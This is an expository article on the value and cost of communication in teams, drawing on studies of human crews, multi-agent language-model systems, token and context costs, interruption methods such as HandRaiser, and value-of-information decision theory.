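The easiest task required six blue blocks. A longer one required 16 blocks in two alternating sequences, and each player could deliver only one colour. The hardest required six blocks of five colours in an irregular order, so players had to know which block the team needed next. Teams sent 1.4 messages per block on the easiest task, 2.4 on the longer one and 3.4 on the hardest. They also took longer per block, at 15, 21 and 26 seconds respectively.

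On all the tasks, players volunteered information far more often than they asked for it. The researchers compared the five fastest teams with the five slowest, leaving out the three in between, and found that the fast teams had higher anticipation ratios on the two more demanding tasks. They also divided volunteered messages into deliberative ones, about the blocks the team still had to deliver, and reactive ones, which were other status updates. For example, "Room A2 contains a yellow block" was deliberative if the team still needed a yellow one, and "I am in Room A1" was reactive.

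On the hardest task, the fast teams sent deliberative messages at a higher rate than the slow teams (p = .039). On the easiest task, the slow teams sent more reactive messages than the fast teams. Hearing about the team's next goals seems to have helped, while reports of where everyone was standing seem to have mostly added to the overhead.

That is a lot to conclude from comparing five teams with five, since one unusually chatty or well-organised team could produce much of the difference. The p-value of .039 also misses the stricter threshold of .017 that the researchers set to allow for multiple comparisons. The rates seem to be messages per second, so a fast team that sends as many messages as a slow one has a higher rate because it finishes sooner. Fast teams may also have had more to say about the next blocks because they had already found them. The study gives a good reason to train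 teams to announce their next goals and see whether they speed up, as the researchers recommend, but it does not show that they would.

Research on airline crews provides some independent support. *Analysis of Team Communications in "Human-in-the-Loop" Experiments* (Hutchins, Hocevar and Kemple, 1999) describes a flight-simulator study by the psychologist Judith Orasanu. The captains of crews that made fewer errors stated more of their plans and intentions, explained more and gave more warnings. These messages, too, are mostly about what is going to happen, but these captains said it explicitly and did not rely on the crew to guess.

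### How strongly talk goes with success

A single experiment with a dozen teams can easily mislead, so it helps to look at many studies together. *Does team communication represent a one-size-fits-all approach?* (Marlow, Lacerenza and colleagues, 2018) combined 150 studies covering 9,702 teams, from student groups in laboratories to surgical and management teams. It used each study's correlation between communication and performance, which would be 0 if the two were unrelated and 1 if they rose together perfectly. The researchers corrected the correlations upwards because unreliable measurements make a relationship look weaker than it is.

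| What the studies measured | Studies | Teams | Corrected correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication of any kind | 150 | 9,702 | 0.31 |
| Quality of communication | 78 | 4,662 | 0.36 |
| Frequency of communication | 51 | 3,349 | 0.19 |
| Information elaboration | 11 | 747 | 0.52 |
| Number of messages, counted | 10 | 449 | 0.15 |

Quality here means how clearly and effectively members pass on what the others need. Information elaboration means how much the team discusses and uses the information its members share. Frequency is the volume of communication, which some studies measured using members' own estimates and others using counts of things like emails.

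Teams that communicated more often tended to perform better, though frequency was less strongly related to performance than quality was. If frequency and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.19 means that about 56 out of every 100 teams that talk more than average also perform better than average, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. For information elaboration, which means making good use of what teammates say, the figure is about 67.

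The average correlation for frequency is 0.19, but Marlow and colleagues estimate that in most settings the true correlation lies somewhere between −0.13 and 0.51. On their figures, more talk goes with worse results in roughly one setting in five. They suggest that too much communication can bury important details under irrelevant ones, but they could not test whether talking more does harm beyond some point. That would have required putting all the studies on one scale, and few reported how much their teams talked on average. In some studies, people reported the number of meetings, calls and emails in a week, and in others they chose between options such as "once a month" and "once a week". A team therefore can't use the average correlation to judge whether it is already talking too much.

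The high figure for information elaboration also needs care, because researchers measure it partly by asking whether the team used the information it had, which is close to asking whether the team did its job well. People who know that their team succeeded may also remember its discussions as better than they were. However, the correlation was much the same whether members rated their own communication (0.32) or outside observers did (0.29), which is some evidence against such a bias.

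Correlations like these do not show that communication causes success. A team that is doing well may find it easier to talk, and a team in trouble may talk more as a result. These effects can push the correlation in either direction. In the block-delivery game, the same teams sent more messages and worked more slowly on the harder tasks, but this is not evidence that the messages made the blocks harder to find.

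The link between communication and performance was also stronger in teams whose members had worked together for longer. Marlow and colleagues had expected this, partly because people who know one another's expertise can go straight to the right person. The correlation was 0.10 in teams that communicated only through electronic tools, against 0.32 in teams that met face to face. The researchers suggest that people find it harder to tell whether a message has got through when they can't see nods and other signs.

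### When teams say too little

*Coordination, Overload and Team Performance* (Fussell, Kraut and colleagues, 1998) found that how much management teams communicated, what they communicated about and which technologies they used all helped to predict how well coordinated and how overloaded they were. Only coordination predicted success. Sperry's naval data point the same way, with the four members under the officer rating their workload slightly higher in the best teams than in the weakest, 9.6 against 8.6. A team can apparently put up with some overload if the messages that cause it also keep everyone coordinated. Both results come from small groups of teams, though, and neither shows that overload is harmless in jobs where a moment's distraction can kill someone.

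Groups can also fail because their members keep useful facts to themselves, often without meaning to. Since 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus have argued that groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows and to neglect what only one member knows. Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose four people are in a meeting and each has a 30% chance of mentioning any particular fact they know. A fact that only one of them knows has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact that all four know has a chance of 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%.

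On a hospital ward, for example, four members of staff might be deciding whether a patient can go home. All of them know that the patient's temperature is normal, but only the night nurse knows that the patient fell at three in the morning. They could discuss the temperature several times without the fall coming up, because the other three have no reason to ask about it. Everyone would leave thinking the discussion had been thorough.

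In 2009, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined studies of information sharing. According to Marlow and colleagues, they found that teams did better both when members shared information openly in general and when they shared facts that only one of them held, and that the second predicted performance better. This partly supports implicit coordination, since a night nurse should report a patient's fall without being asked. But it goes against general advice to talk less, because a team that halves its messages may drop the one about the fall and keep the repeated ones.

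In some jobs people repeat things on purpose. When an air traffic controller tells a pilot to descend to a certain height, the pilot reads the instruction back and the controller listens for mistakes. Hospital staff do the same with spoken drug orders. Nearly every read-back is pure overhead, since it tells the first speaker nothing new, but the practice is worthwhile because the rare mistake can be so serious. Suppose a read-back takes five seconds and catches a mistake once in every 200 messages. Each mistake caught then takes the team 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, of read-backs. That is too long if the message is about the order in which to tidy a cupboard, but well worth the time if it gives the dose of a heart drug.

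The naval studies include acknowledgments such as "roger", which are similar to read-backs. They take less time but confirm only that a message has arrived, not that the listener heard it correctly. Sperry's best teams made 64% more acknowledgments per minute than the weakest, the largest difference in the table. Acknowledgments may matter because people who get no reply may repeat their request, so leaving out the "roger" can add more messages than it saves. In early results from another series of military simulations, Hutchins and colleagues found that low-performing teams often failed to acknowledge messages or to say who was speaking and to whom.

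Standard phrases and read-backs make a team predictable, but a team also has to change how it communicates when circumstances change. David et al. (2026) argue that teams stay resilient partly by changing how they coordinate as they work, for example by letting the person with the most relevant expertise lead for a while. A fixed rule about who reports to whom could get in the way. Repeating a message also doesn't protect a team if the message is false. The captain of the Vincennes was told that an aircraft was descending when it was climbing, and a perfect read-back would only have confirmed that he had heard the report.

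## What messages cost artificial agents

An artificial agent can take only so many steps and send only so much to its teammates, and one that runs on a language model can consider only so much text at once. Messages count toward all these limits, and teammates may have to wait while an agent produces them. In some ways, though, a message disrupts a program less than it disrupts a nurse, because a program doesn't lose count of tablets when someone speaks to it.

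### Steps, bandwidth and delay

Many agents, like the table-carrying robot, can either act or speak at each step, but not both. For a language model agent, a step is one call to the model, in which it can use a tool or write to a teammate.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes how teams of AI agents wasted steps in PlanCraft, a test based on the game Minecraft. To make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the blocks on the crafting grid and made the wall. In a team with a coordinator, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third made the wall. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between the agents used up part of the same allowance as the work.

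Bandwidth is how much information a channel can carry in a given time. Two robots with a weak radio link may be able to exchange their positions but not their camera images. Language models on the same network rarely have this problem, but communicating in words limits them in another way. *Beyond tokens* (2026) explains that a model's internal state encodes the alternatives it considered and how likely each was, whereas its output is a single choice. Suppose a model puts a 55% chance on a missing file being in folder A and 45% on folder B. If it writes "The file is in folder A", its teammate doesn't learn that B was nearly as likely. It could write "probably A, but try B next", but that takes more tokens, the units of text a language model reads and writes, each roughly a short word or part of one. The paper surveys ways for models to pass each other their internal states directly, which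 would avoid both the loss and some of the computing.

Most of the delay comes from writing. *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) explains that reading and writing a token take a similar amount of calculation, but the hardware has to reload the model's weights for each token it writes. Model providers charge about four to ten times as much for a token written as for one read. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a 300-token message takes six seconds, and five agents speaking in turn need 30 seconds for one round. If they all wrote at once, the round would take six seconds, but none of them could respond to the others until the next round.

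### Tokens written and reread

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) approximates the tokens a message uses as twice its length, because one agent writes it and another reads it. A 300-token message therefore uses about 600 tokens. A message uses many more tokens in a group conversation, where every agent reads it, often more than once. A language model keeps nothing between calls, so each agent typically gets the whole transcript again before it speaks.

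If five agents each write 300 tokens in each of three rounds, all writing at the same time, they write 4,500 tokens in total. Before the second round, each agent reads the 1,500 tokens from the first, and before the third, each reads the 3,000 tokens from the first two. Each agent therefore reads 4,500 tokens, and the team reads 22,500.

| Agents | Rounds | Tokens written | Tokens reread |
|---|---|---|---|
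| 5 | 3 | 4,500 | 22,500 |
| 10 | 3 | 9,000 | 90,000 |
| 5 | 6 | 9,000 | 112,500 |

If *n* agents each write *m* tokens in each of *R* rounds, they write *nmR* tokens and reread *n*²*mR*(*R* − 1)/2. Doubling the team quadruples the reading, because there are twice as many readers and each has twice as much to read. Doubling the rounds from three to six multiplies the reading by five.

Software can reduce this by storing the results of processing text, so that each agent processes only the messages that are new to it. The five agents would then process 15,000 tokens instead of 22,500, and ten agents would process 60,000 instead of 90,000. This greatly reduces processing in long conversations, but doubling the team still quadruples the number of tokens processed.

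Measurements of a real team give a similar ratio. In *MOC* (2026), a team of agents attempting the 164 short programming problems in the HumanEval test read 594,629 tokens and wrote 133,708, or about 4.4 tokens read for each one written. Some of that reading was the agents' instructions and the problems. In that run, 30% of the possible links between agents were in use. Raising this to 70% increased the reading by 12%, and the team solved 138 problems instead of 136.

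Such small gains suggest that agents don't need to read everything their teammates write. *GoAgent* (2026) describes a method that removes unnecessary links between groups of agents. The method used 17% fewer tokens than the best earlier method while keeping accuracy high. Agents can also send shorter messages. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) argues that agents waste the most when they pass on their reasoning, because every later agent has to read it again. It proposes that they share only their actions, the state of the task and results that others can reuse. If 200 of the 300 tokens in each message were reasoning, leaving them out would cut the five agents' reading from 22,500 tokens to 7,500.

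### Whether extra text distracts a language model

A model's context window is the amount of text it can consider at once, and the largest windows now hold about a million tokens. The ten agents' transcript is only 9,000 tokens, so a short conversation rarely fills a window. It matters more whether a teammate's messages make a model worse at its task well before the window is full, as a conversation can make a person worse at driving.

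Language models have less trouble than people picking up where they left off after an interruption, because the earlier text is still in their context window. But extra text can lower a model's accuracy, an effect researchers call context rot.

Prompt length alone seems to do little harm to some recent models' accuracy. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested this by adding thousands of irrelevant puzzles to the prompts of models solving a puzzle of the same type. When the prompt grew from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.0%, and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%. Neither fall was statistically significant over ten runs.

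Text that is easy to mistake for the answer does more harm. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on factual questions to be answered from a collection of passages. The paper varied the length of the collection and the share of "hard" distractors, which resemble the passage with the answer; the rest of the filler was easy to rule out. The table shows the percentage of questions the model got right.

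| Share of distractors that were hard | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 88.0 | 87.0 |
| 10% | 89.5 | 80.0 | 72.5 |
| All | 82.5 | 73.5 | 62.0 |

With easy filler, making the text 32 times longer lowered the model's score by only two percentage points. At the longest length, making a tenth of the distractors hard lowered it by another 14.5 points, more than half the drop from making them all hard. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) similarly finds that, in retrieval, most of the loss that grows with length comes from statements that compete with the right one. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), models wrote more reasoning when a distractor resembled the question but were still less accurate. Longer distractors did not make them write more.

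The effect of text length also depends on the task. According to *ATLAS* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for finding information fell from 85.0 to 49.7 when the maximum text length rose from 128,000 tokens to a million, but its score for learning from examples in the text remained high, at 98.3.

Messages from teammates are probably closer to hard distractors than harmless filler, because they are about the same task. If three agents suggest different dates for a meeting, two of the dates are wrong, but all three look like answers. However, the experiments above used documents and puzzles, not teammates' messages.

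Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed conversations between agents in 3,211 failed runs on tasks that included medical questions, coding and finance. Many of the failures emerged only after the agents saw one another's answers. For example, agents agreed too early or abandoned a correct answer that only a minority had given. Because the study's taxonomy of failures covers only failed runs, it can't show how often seeing a teammate's answer corrected a mistake.

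Deleting old text from an agent's history can make success fall faster as tasks get longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested agents on tasks of 2 to 32 dependent steps. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% when agents kept their natural history, about 33% when researchers padded it with extra text, and about 50% when they shortened it. The agents evidently needed some of the deleted text.

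Shorter contexts can help in other tasks. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that four leading models often gave up a long search, or gave an uncertain wrong answer, long before their context windows were full. Methods that kept the context shorter led them to keep searching. So a team that shortens its transcript has to work out which parts its members still need.

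### When a team does better than one agent

If one agent has all the information, splitting the work among several may not help. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue against it using the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. Let *C* be everything a single agent can see, *M* a message written from *C*, and *Y* the right answer. By the inequality, *M* can't contain more information about *Y* than *C* does.

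An agent with the full text can do at least as well as a teammate who reads only a message written from it. Suppose the teammate gets the answer right 70% of the time. The agent could write the same message, ignore everything else and answer as the teammate would, and would also be right 70% of the time. If it uses the rest of the text, it may do better.

This argument assumes that the agent uses its whole context perfectly and that all the information starts in one place. The experiments on context rot show that the first assumption is not always true, so a team that divides up a long text may find something a single agent overlooks. The second does not hold for a robot that needs to know which room a nurse will enter. The robot does not start with that information, so a message from the nurse can only help it choose.

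Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on questions that require several linked facts, such as where the composer of a film's music was born. They compared one agent with five kinds of team, using Qwen3, a version of DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models, and gave each system the same limit on thinking tokens. With a limit of 1,000, the single agent answered 41.8% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 38.8% for teams that debated and 37.9% for teams that passed their work along a chain. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent got 42.6%, debating teams 42.0% and chains 38.7%. The teams did better than the single agent with a limit of 100 tokens, but at that limit neither could produce useful reasoning.

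The single agent often used far fewer thinking tokens than the limit allowed. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about half as many thinking tokens alone as it did in a chain, yet the chain did no better.

When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the text's tokens with random ones, the chain of agents did clearly better than the single agent. When they only added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single agent stayed ahead. A team may therefore be worth the messages it sends when the information is badly corrupted, but moderate distraction does not seem to be enough.

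Teams can do much better when the task divides into parts. Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of task, model and type of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In "independent" teams, the agents exchanged no messages, and a program combined their answers. In "centralised" teams, a coordinator assigned the work and checked it. In "decentralised" teams, the agents debated each other. "Hybrid" teams had a coordinator and some direct messages between the other agents. The table shows average success rates.

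| Task | Single agent | Best type of team | Change with best team | Change with worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +80.8% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +1.7% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2.1% | −15% |
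| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39.1% | −70% |

Across all tasks and types of team, the average change was −0.3%, so the benefit depended almost entirely on the task. In the financial task, one agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the coordinator could then combine their findings. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before, so the agents had little work to divide. The results for software and command-line tasks are less certain, because Kim and colleagues used only 20 examples of each.

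Even when teams succeeded, they took many more turns than a single agent, which averaged 7.2. A centralised team averaged 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Kim and colleagues matched the total number of reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt, so teams had fewer tokens for each turn. The single agent had about 670 per turn, the centralised team 170 and the hybrid team 110. *PACE* (2026) describes the same problem with a formula that subtracts the tokens used by each agent's instructions and message history from the total budget, then divides the rest by the number of agents times the number of rounds.

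Messages still helped the teams that sent them. Independent teams, whose agents worked without talking to one another, succeeded 37.0% of the time overall, compared with 47.7% for decentralised teams, 46.3% for centralised teams and 45.2% for hybrid ones. It seems that agents working separately repeated one another's mistakes, and that talking let teams catch some of these. But talking usually only brought a team back to the level of a single agent, which succeeded 46.6% of the time.

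Kim and colleagues also conclude that success stops improving at about 0.39 messages per turn, though their evidence is weak. The three types of team that communicated sent between 0.24 and 0.41 messages per turn, but multiplying these rates by the number of turns gives about 11 messages per task for all three. The comparison therefore shows little about the effect of sending more messages.

Their most reliable finding is that teams gain less when a single agent is good at the task. Adding agents tends to make results worse once one agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Newer models pass that level on more tasks, so a team that was worth having in 2025 may no longer be. The threshold is only a rough guide, since decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks where the single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time.

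The best team size also varies. Kim and colleagues tried teams of up to nine agents on two Gemini models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer when the agents debated. On app-building tasks, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, though the team's total token use kept rising beyond that size. Token use measures cost but not the quality of the apps.

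Teams can also fail because they say too little. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,642 records of teams in seven software frameworks, whose failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. They sorted the failures into 14 types. In 6.8% of cases an agent went ahead without asking for a clarification it needed, in 1.9% it ignored what another agent had told it, and in 0.85% it withheld useful information. Two changes to how one team worked raised its success by 9.4% and 15.6%, so a team's design can matter as well as its model. The study used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer ones may fail less often or in different ways.

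### Letting the listener cut a message short

One way to save tokens is to make speakers write less, by instructing them to or by training them with penalties or fixed budgets for messages. But a speaker may not know how much its listener already understands. In a word-guessing game, one listener may guess "alarm clock" from a few words while another needs two sentences. *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* therefore introduces HandRaiser, a method that lets the listener decide when to interrupt.

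The speaker sends its message in chunks, normally of 16 tokens. After each chunk, the listener writes one token, "yes" to interrupt or "no" to keep listening. After a "yes", the speaker stops and the listener replies. This leaves the message unfinished, which benefits the team if the rest was unnecessary.

The checks use tokens too. A message of *L* tokens sent in chunks of *c* tokens needs about *L*/*c* checks, and an interruption saves at least one chunk, or *c* tokens. If each check uses one token, *c* must be larger than *L*/*c* to guarantee a net saving whenever the listener interrupts, so a chunk should be longer than the square root of the message's length. For a message of 300 tokens, the square root is about 17.3. Chunks of 20 tokens would need at most 15 checks, and an interruption would save at least 20 tokens. Chunks of 5 would need up to 60 checks, and an interruption might save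 only 5 tokens.

The rule may not save tokens overall. If the listener never interrupts, the checks only add overhead, and if it interrupts too early, the team may need extra rounds to recover. To account for this, the researchers trained the listener on simulated conversations. For a point at which the listener could interrupt, they simulated the rest of the conversation several times after an interruption and averaged the total tokens and the success rate. They then compared these averages with the results when the speaker finished. They labelled the point "yes" if interrupting used fewer tokens without reducing success, and "no" otherwise. They trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters to predict these labels.

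They tested the method on the word-guessing game, on scheduling meetings between three agents, and on a debate in which a moderator chose between two answers. The table gives results for the smaller listener, averaged over three speakers. Each cell shows the success rate, then the number of tokens the agents wrote in total.

| Method | Word guessing | Meeting scheduling | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
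| Speaker always finishes | 0.743; 346 | 0.273; 1,361 | 0.520; 1,531 |
| Speaker told to be concise | 0.753; 277 | 0.257; 1,155 | 0.523; 829 |
| Listener told it may interrupt | 0.500; 461 | 0.200; 1,778 | 0.537; 1,690 |
| HandRaiser | 0.743; 262 | 0.307; 1,042 | 0.583; 782 |

HandRaiser reduced the tokens written by 24.3%, 23.4% and 48.9% on the three tasks, an average of 32.2%, without lowering success. Simply telling the speaker to be concise cut the tokens by about 27% on average, and HandRaiser used only 5% to 10% fewer than that. The researchers don't claim that HandRaiser beats every method of shortening messages, and they point out that a team can use it together with such a method.

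Listeners did badly when they had only a prompt telling them they could interrupt. In the word-guessing game, success fell from 0.743 to 0.500 while token use rose from 346 to 461. The listeners tended to interrupt before they had heard enough, and they needed extra messages to recover the missing information. In meeting scheduling, they interrupted after the first chunk 87.6% of the time, although a typical message was almost four chunks long.

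To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-4o rate its own understanding after each chunk. Even when its guess at the word was wrong, it usually rated its understanding as "good" or "fully". A model that overestimates its understanding will naturally interrupt too soon. Training reduced the problem but did not remove it. HandRaiser sometimes interrupted just after the speaker had said that the last guess was wrong, and so missed the new clue. In meeting scheduling, it sometimes interrupted after hearing when a free period started but before hearing when it ended.

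The benefit was also less clear when all three agents in the scheduling task could interrupt. Messages fell from 103 to 64 tokens per round, but the number of rounds rose from 13.4 to 20.3, which offset most of the saving. The researchers had not retrained the listener for this setting.

The models in these tests, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, date from 2024. A newer model might judge better when it has heard enough, or write shorter messages to begin with. The method is meant only for conversations between programs, since a person might mind being cut off. The square-root rule does not depend on the model, but it counts only the tokens that agents write. In a group where everyone rereads the transcript, a shorter message would also reduce the number of tokens each later reader has to read.

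## Weighing the value of a message against its cost

To decide whether to ask "Room A or room B?", the robot at the cupboard has to weigh a better chance of fetching the right item against the risk that the nurse loses count of the tablets. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, measures both in the same unit, such as points or dollars. An agent should speak if the expected gain from a better decision is larger than the expected cost of the message. "Expected" means averaged over everything that might happen, with likelier possibilities counting for more.

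### What an answer is worth

Suppose the robot puts a 60% chance on the nurse going into room A and 40% on room B. Fetching the right item is worth 10 points, and fetching the wrong one is worth 4 because the robot has to make a second trip while the nurse waits. Guessing room A gives an expected 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 points and guessing room B gives 6.4, so A is the better guess. If the robot asks and the answer is sure to be right, it gets 10 points whichever room the nurse names, which is 2.4 more than guessing A.

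This gain is the value of information: how much better the expected result of a decision becomes if the decision-maker learns a fact first. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the idea in a 1961 book on statistical decisions, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to AI agents that can question their users. In their notation:

*V*(*b*) = max over *a* of Σ *b*(*θ*) *U*(*θ*, *a*)

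VoI(*q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) *V*(*b*′) − *V*(*b*)

Here *b* is the agent's belief, the probability it gives to each possible state *θ*, and *U*(*θ*, *a*) is the value of action *a* if *θ* is true. *V*(*b*) is the expected value of the best action the agent can take now, which on the ward is 7.6. Each possible answer *y* to a question *q* has probability *p*(*y*) and would change the belief to *b*′. The robot expects to hear "room A" with probability 0.6 and "room B" with probability 0.4. After either answer its best action is worth 10, so the value of asking is 10 − 7.6 = 2.4.

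With only two rooms, a quicker way to find the value of asking is to multiply the chance that the robot's guess is wrong by the points a mistake loses (0.4 × 6). A robot that was 90% sure of room A would gain only 0.6 from asking. If the wrong item could hurt a patient and so scored −10 instead of 4, the same question would be worth 0.4 × 20 = 8 points. If both patients needed the same dressing, the answer would be worth nothing, however unsure the robot was about the room. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes the general point that an answer has no positive value of information unless it changes the agent's beliefs, what the agent has permission to do, or the value of its later actions.

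Answers can also be wrong, since the robot may mishear in a noisy corridor or the nurse may change plans. Suppose the answer is right 90% of the time. After hearing "room B", the robot should put the chance of room B at (0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1), or about 86%, so it should still follow the answer. It then fetches the right item 90% of the time, for an expected 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 points, a gain of 1.8 instead of 2.4. If the answers were right only 60% of the time, they would be no more accurate than the robot's own guess and would add nothing.

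If a question cost nothing, a perfect reasoner would never do worse on average by asking it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves this for an agent that has the same actions available before and after the answer, since it can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. The proof assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly and then picks the best action. A language model that gets distracted by text resembling the answer does neither, so even a free message can do harm.

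### What an interruption costs

The cost of the question depends on what the nurse is doing, which the robot may not know. Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), deal with this by averaging. Their expected cost of interruption is the average cost of interrupting someone, weighted by how likely each state of their attention is:

ECI(*D*) = Σ *p*(*A* | *E*) × *u*(*D*, *A*)

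*D* is the kind of disruption, such as a phone call, and *A* is a state of attention, such as deep concentration. *E* is the evidence from sensors, *p*(*A* | *E*) is the probability of the state given that evidence, and *u*(*D*, *A*) is the cost of that disruption to someone in that state.

Suppose a question on the ward costs 4 points if the nurse is in deep focus and 0.5 if not. If the two are equally likely, asking costs 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.25 points on average. This is slightly less than the 2.4 points a sure answer adds, so the robot should ask. If the chance of deep focus is 0.7, asking costs 2.95 points on average, so the robot should guess room A. The table shows what the robot gains or loses by asking instead of guessing.

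| Chance of deep focus | Cost of asking | Net gain, answer always right | Net gain, answer right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.55 | +0.85 | +0.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | +0.15 | −0.45 |
| 0.7 | 2.95 | −0.55 | −1.15 |

The best decision changes when the chance of deep focus passes about 54%. If that chance is 50%, a robot that mishears one answer in ten should not ask.

To put numbers into their formula, Horvitz and Apacible asked computer users how many dollars they would pay to avoid each kind of disruption in each state of attention. They report that people were comfortable with this, and medical decision analysts use the same method. An early version of their system at Microsoft had about fifteen states, including "high-focus solo activity", conversation in the office, driving and sleeping. The system also estimated the cost of different ways of delivering the same news. In the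 example they show, a phone call had the highest expected cost, followed by a pager, a full on-screen alert with a chime, and, at the lowest cost, a small silent picture. An assistant can therefore lower the cost of a message by changing how it arrives.

Software estimated the person's state from which program they were using, whether they were typing, how often they switched between programs, and whether their online calendar showed a meeting. It also used a camera to track whether they were facing the screen and a microphone to detect conversation. Two office workers were each filmed over the shoulder for five hours of work, then watched the film and marked when an interruption would have had a low, medium or high cost. The software learned to predict these labels and was tested on two-second slices of the sessions that had been left out of its training. The table shows how often its prediction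 matched the person's own label.

| Evidence used | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the commonest level) | 53% | 37% |
| Calendar only | 53% | 44% |
| Computer activity only | 64% | 60% |
| Computer activity and calendar | 69% | 63% |
| Computer activity, camera and microphone | 69% | 63% |
| Everything | 73% | 64% |

These figures probably overstate how well the program would do on a new day. Person 1's record contained 9,384 slices but only 202 changes of level. The program chose its test slices at random, so most of them came seconds before or after slices it had learned from, in the same stretch of work.

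The interruptibility model did worse on a new person. When trained on person 1, it was right 28% of the time for person 2, and when trained on person 2, it was right 32% of the time for person 1. Both results were below what always guessing the most common level would have achieved. A model trained on data from three people, including these two, reached 55% and 66%. A robot that has learned when one nurse is interruptible should not assume that the same signs apply to another.

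Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, in *BusyBody* (2004), replaced the film with a window that popped up now and then and asked people whether they were busy. After several weeks, models for four people correctly predicted whether they were busy in 87%, 70%, 85% and 71% of test cases. In their example, one participant had priced an interruption at one dollar when busy and nothing when free. If the software estimated a 30% chance that this person was busy, an interruption would have an expected cost of 30 cents. Collecting the answers also interrupted participants, who found the window somewhat annoying.

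Asking one question can be worthwhile when the answer helps with several later messages. *Bayesphone* (Horvitz, Koch and colleagues, 2005) describes a phone that decides whether to ring or send a caller to voicemail. Its owner may skip a meeting listed on their calendar, so the phone can ask beforehand whether they will attend. Suppose the owner is equally likely to attend or skip, and a ringing phone costs them 4 dollars in the meeting and 50 cents outside it. They expect two calls during that hour, each costing 2 dollars if it goes to voicemail. Without asking, the expected cost of ringing is 2.25 dollars per call, so the phone sends both callers to voicemail, at a total cost of 4 dollars. If it asks and learns that the owner is skipping the meeting, it can let both calls ring for a total of 1 dollar. If the owner is attending, both calls still go to voicemail. Asking therefore lowers the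 average total to 2.50 dollars, so it is worthwhile if the question costs the owner less than 1.50. The program correctly predicted the cost of interrupting a meeting for 81 of 100 test appointments, and attendance for 92. Only two people, both on the development team, had used the phone at that point.

### Guess, ask or do nothing

An agent can also choose not to offer help that nobody has requested. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read the email a person had just opened and estimated the probability that they would want to make an appointment. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked whether they wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in the details.

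Suppose that opening the calendar scores 1 if the person wants it and 0 if they don't. Doing nothing scores 0.3 if they want it and 1 if they don't. Asking takes a moment of their time either way, so it scores 0.8 if they want it and 0.7 if they don't. If *p* is the probability that they want the calendar, the expected scores are *p* for acting, 1 − 0.7*p* for doing nothing and 0.7 + 0.1*p* for asking. Doing nothing is best when *p* is below 37.5%, acting is best above about 78%, and asking is best in between, which is Mirsky's "window in the middle". A more burdensome question narrows the window, and if asking scored 0.2 points less in both cases, the window would disappear.

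People seem to weigh questions in a similar way. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, gave 125 people scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. When the list was long, participants with no hint of the customer's taste were more likely to ask what the customer wanted. When the list was short, having a hint made no reliable difference to whether they asked, and participants without one tended to recite the whole list, which took little effort.

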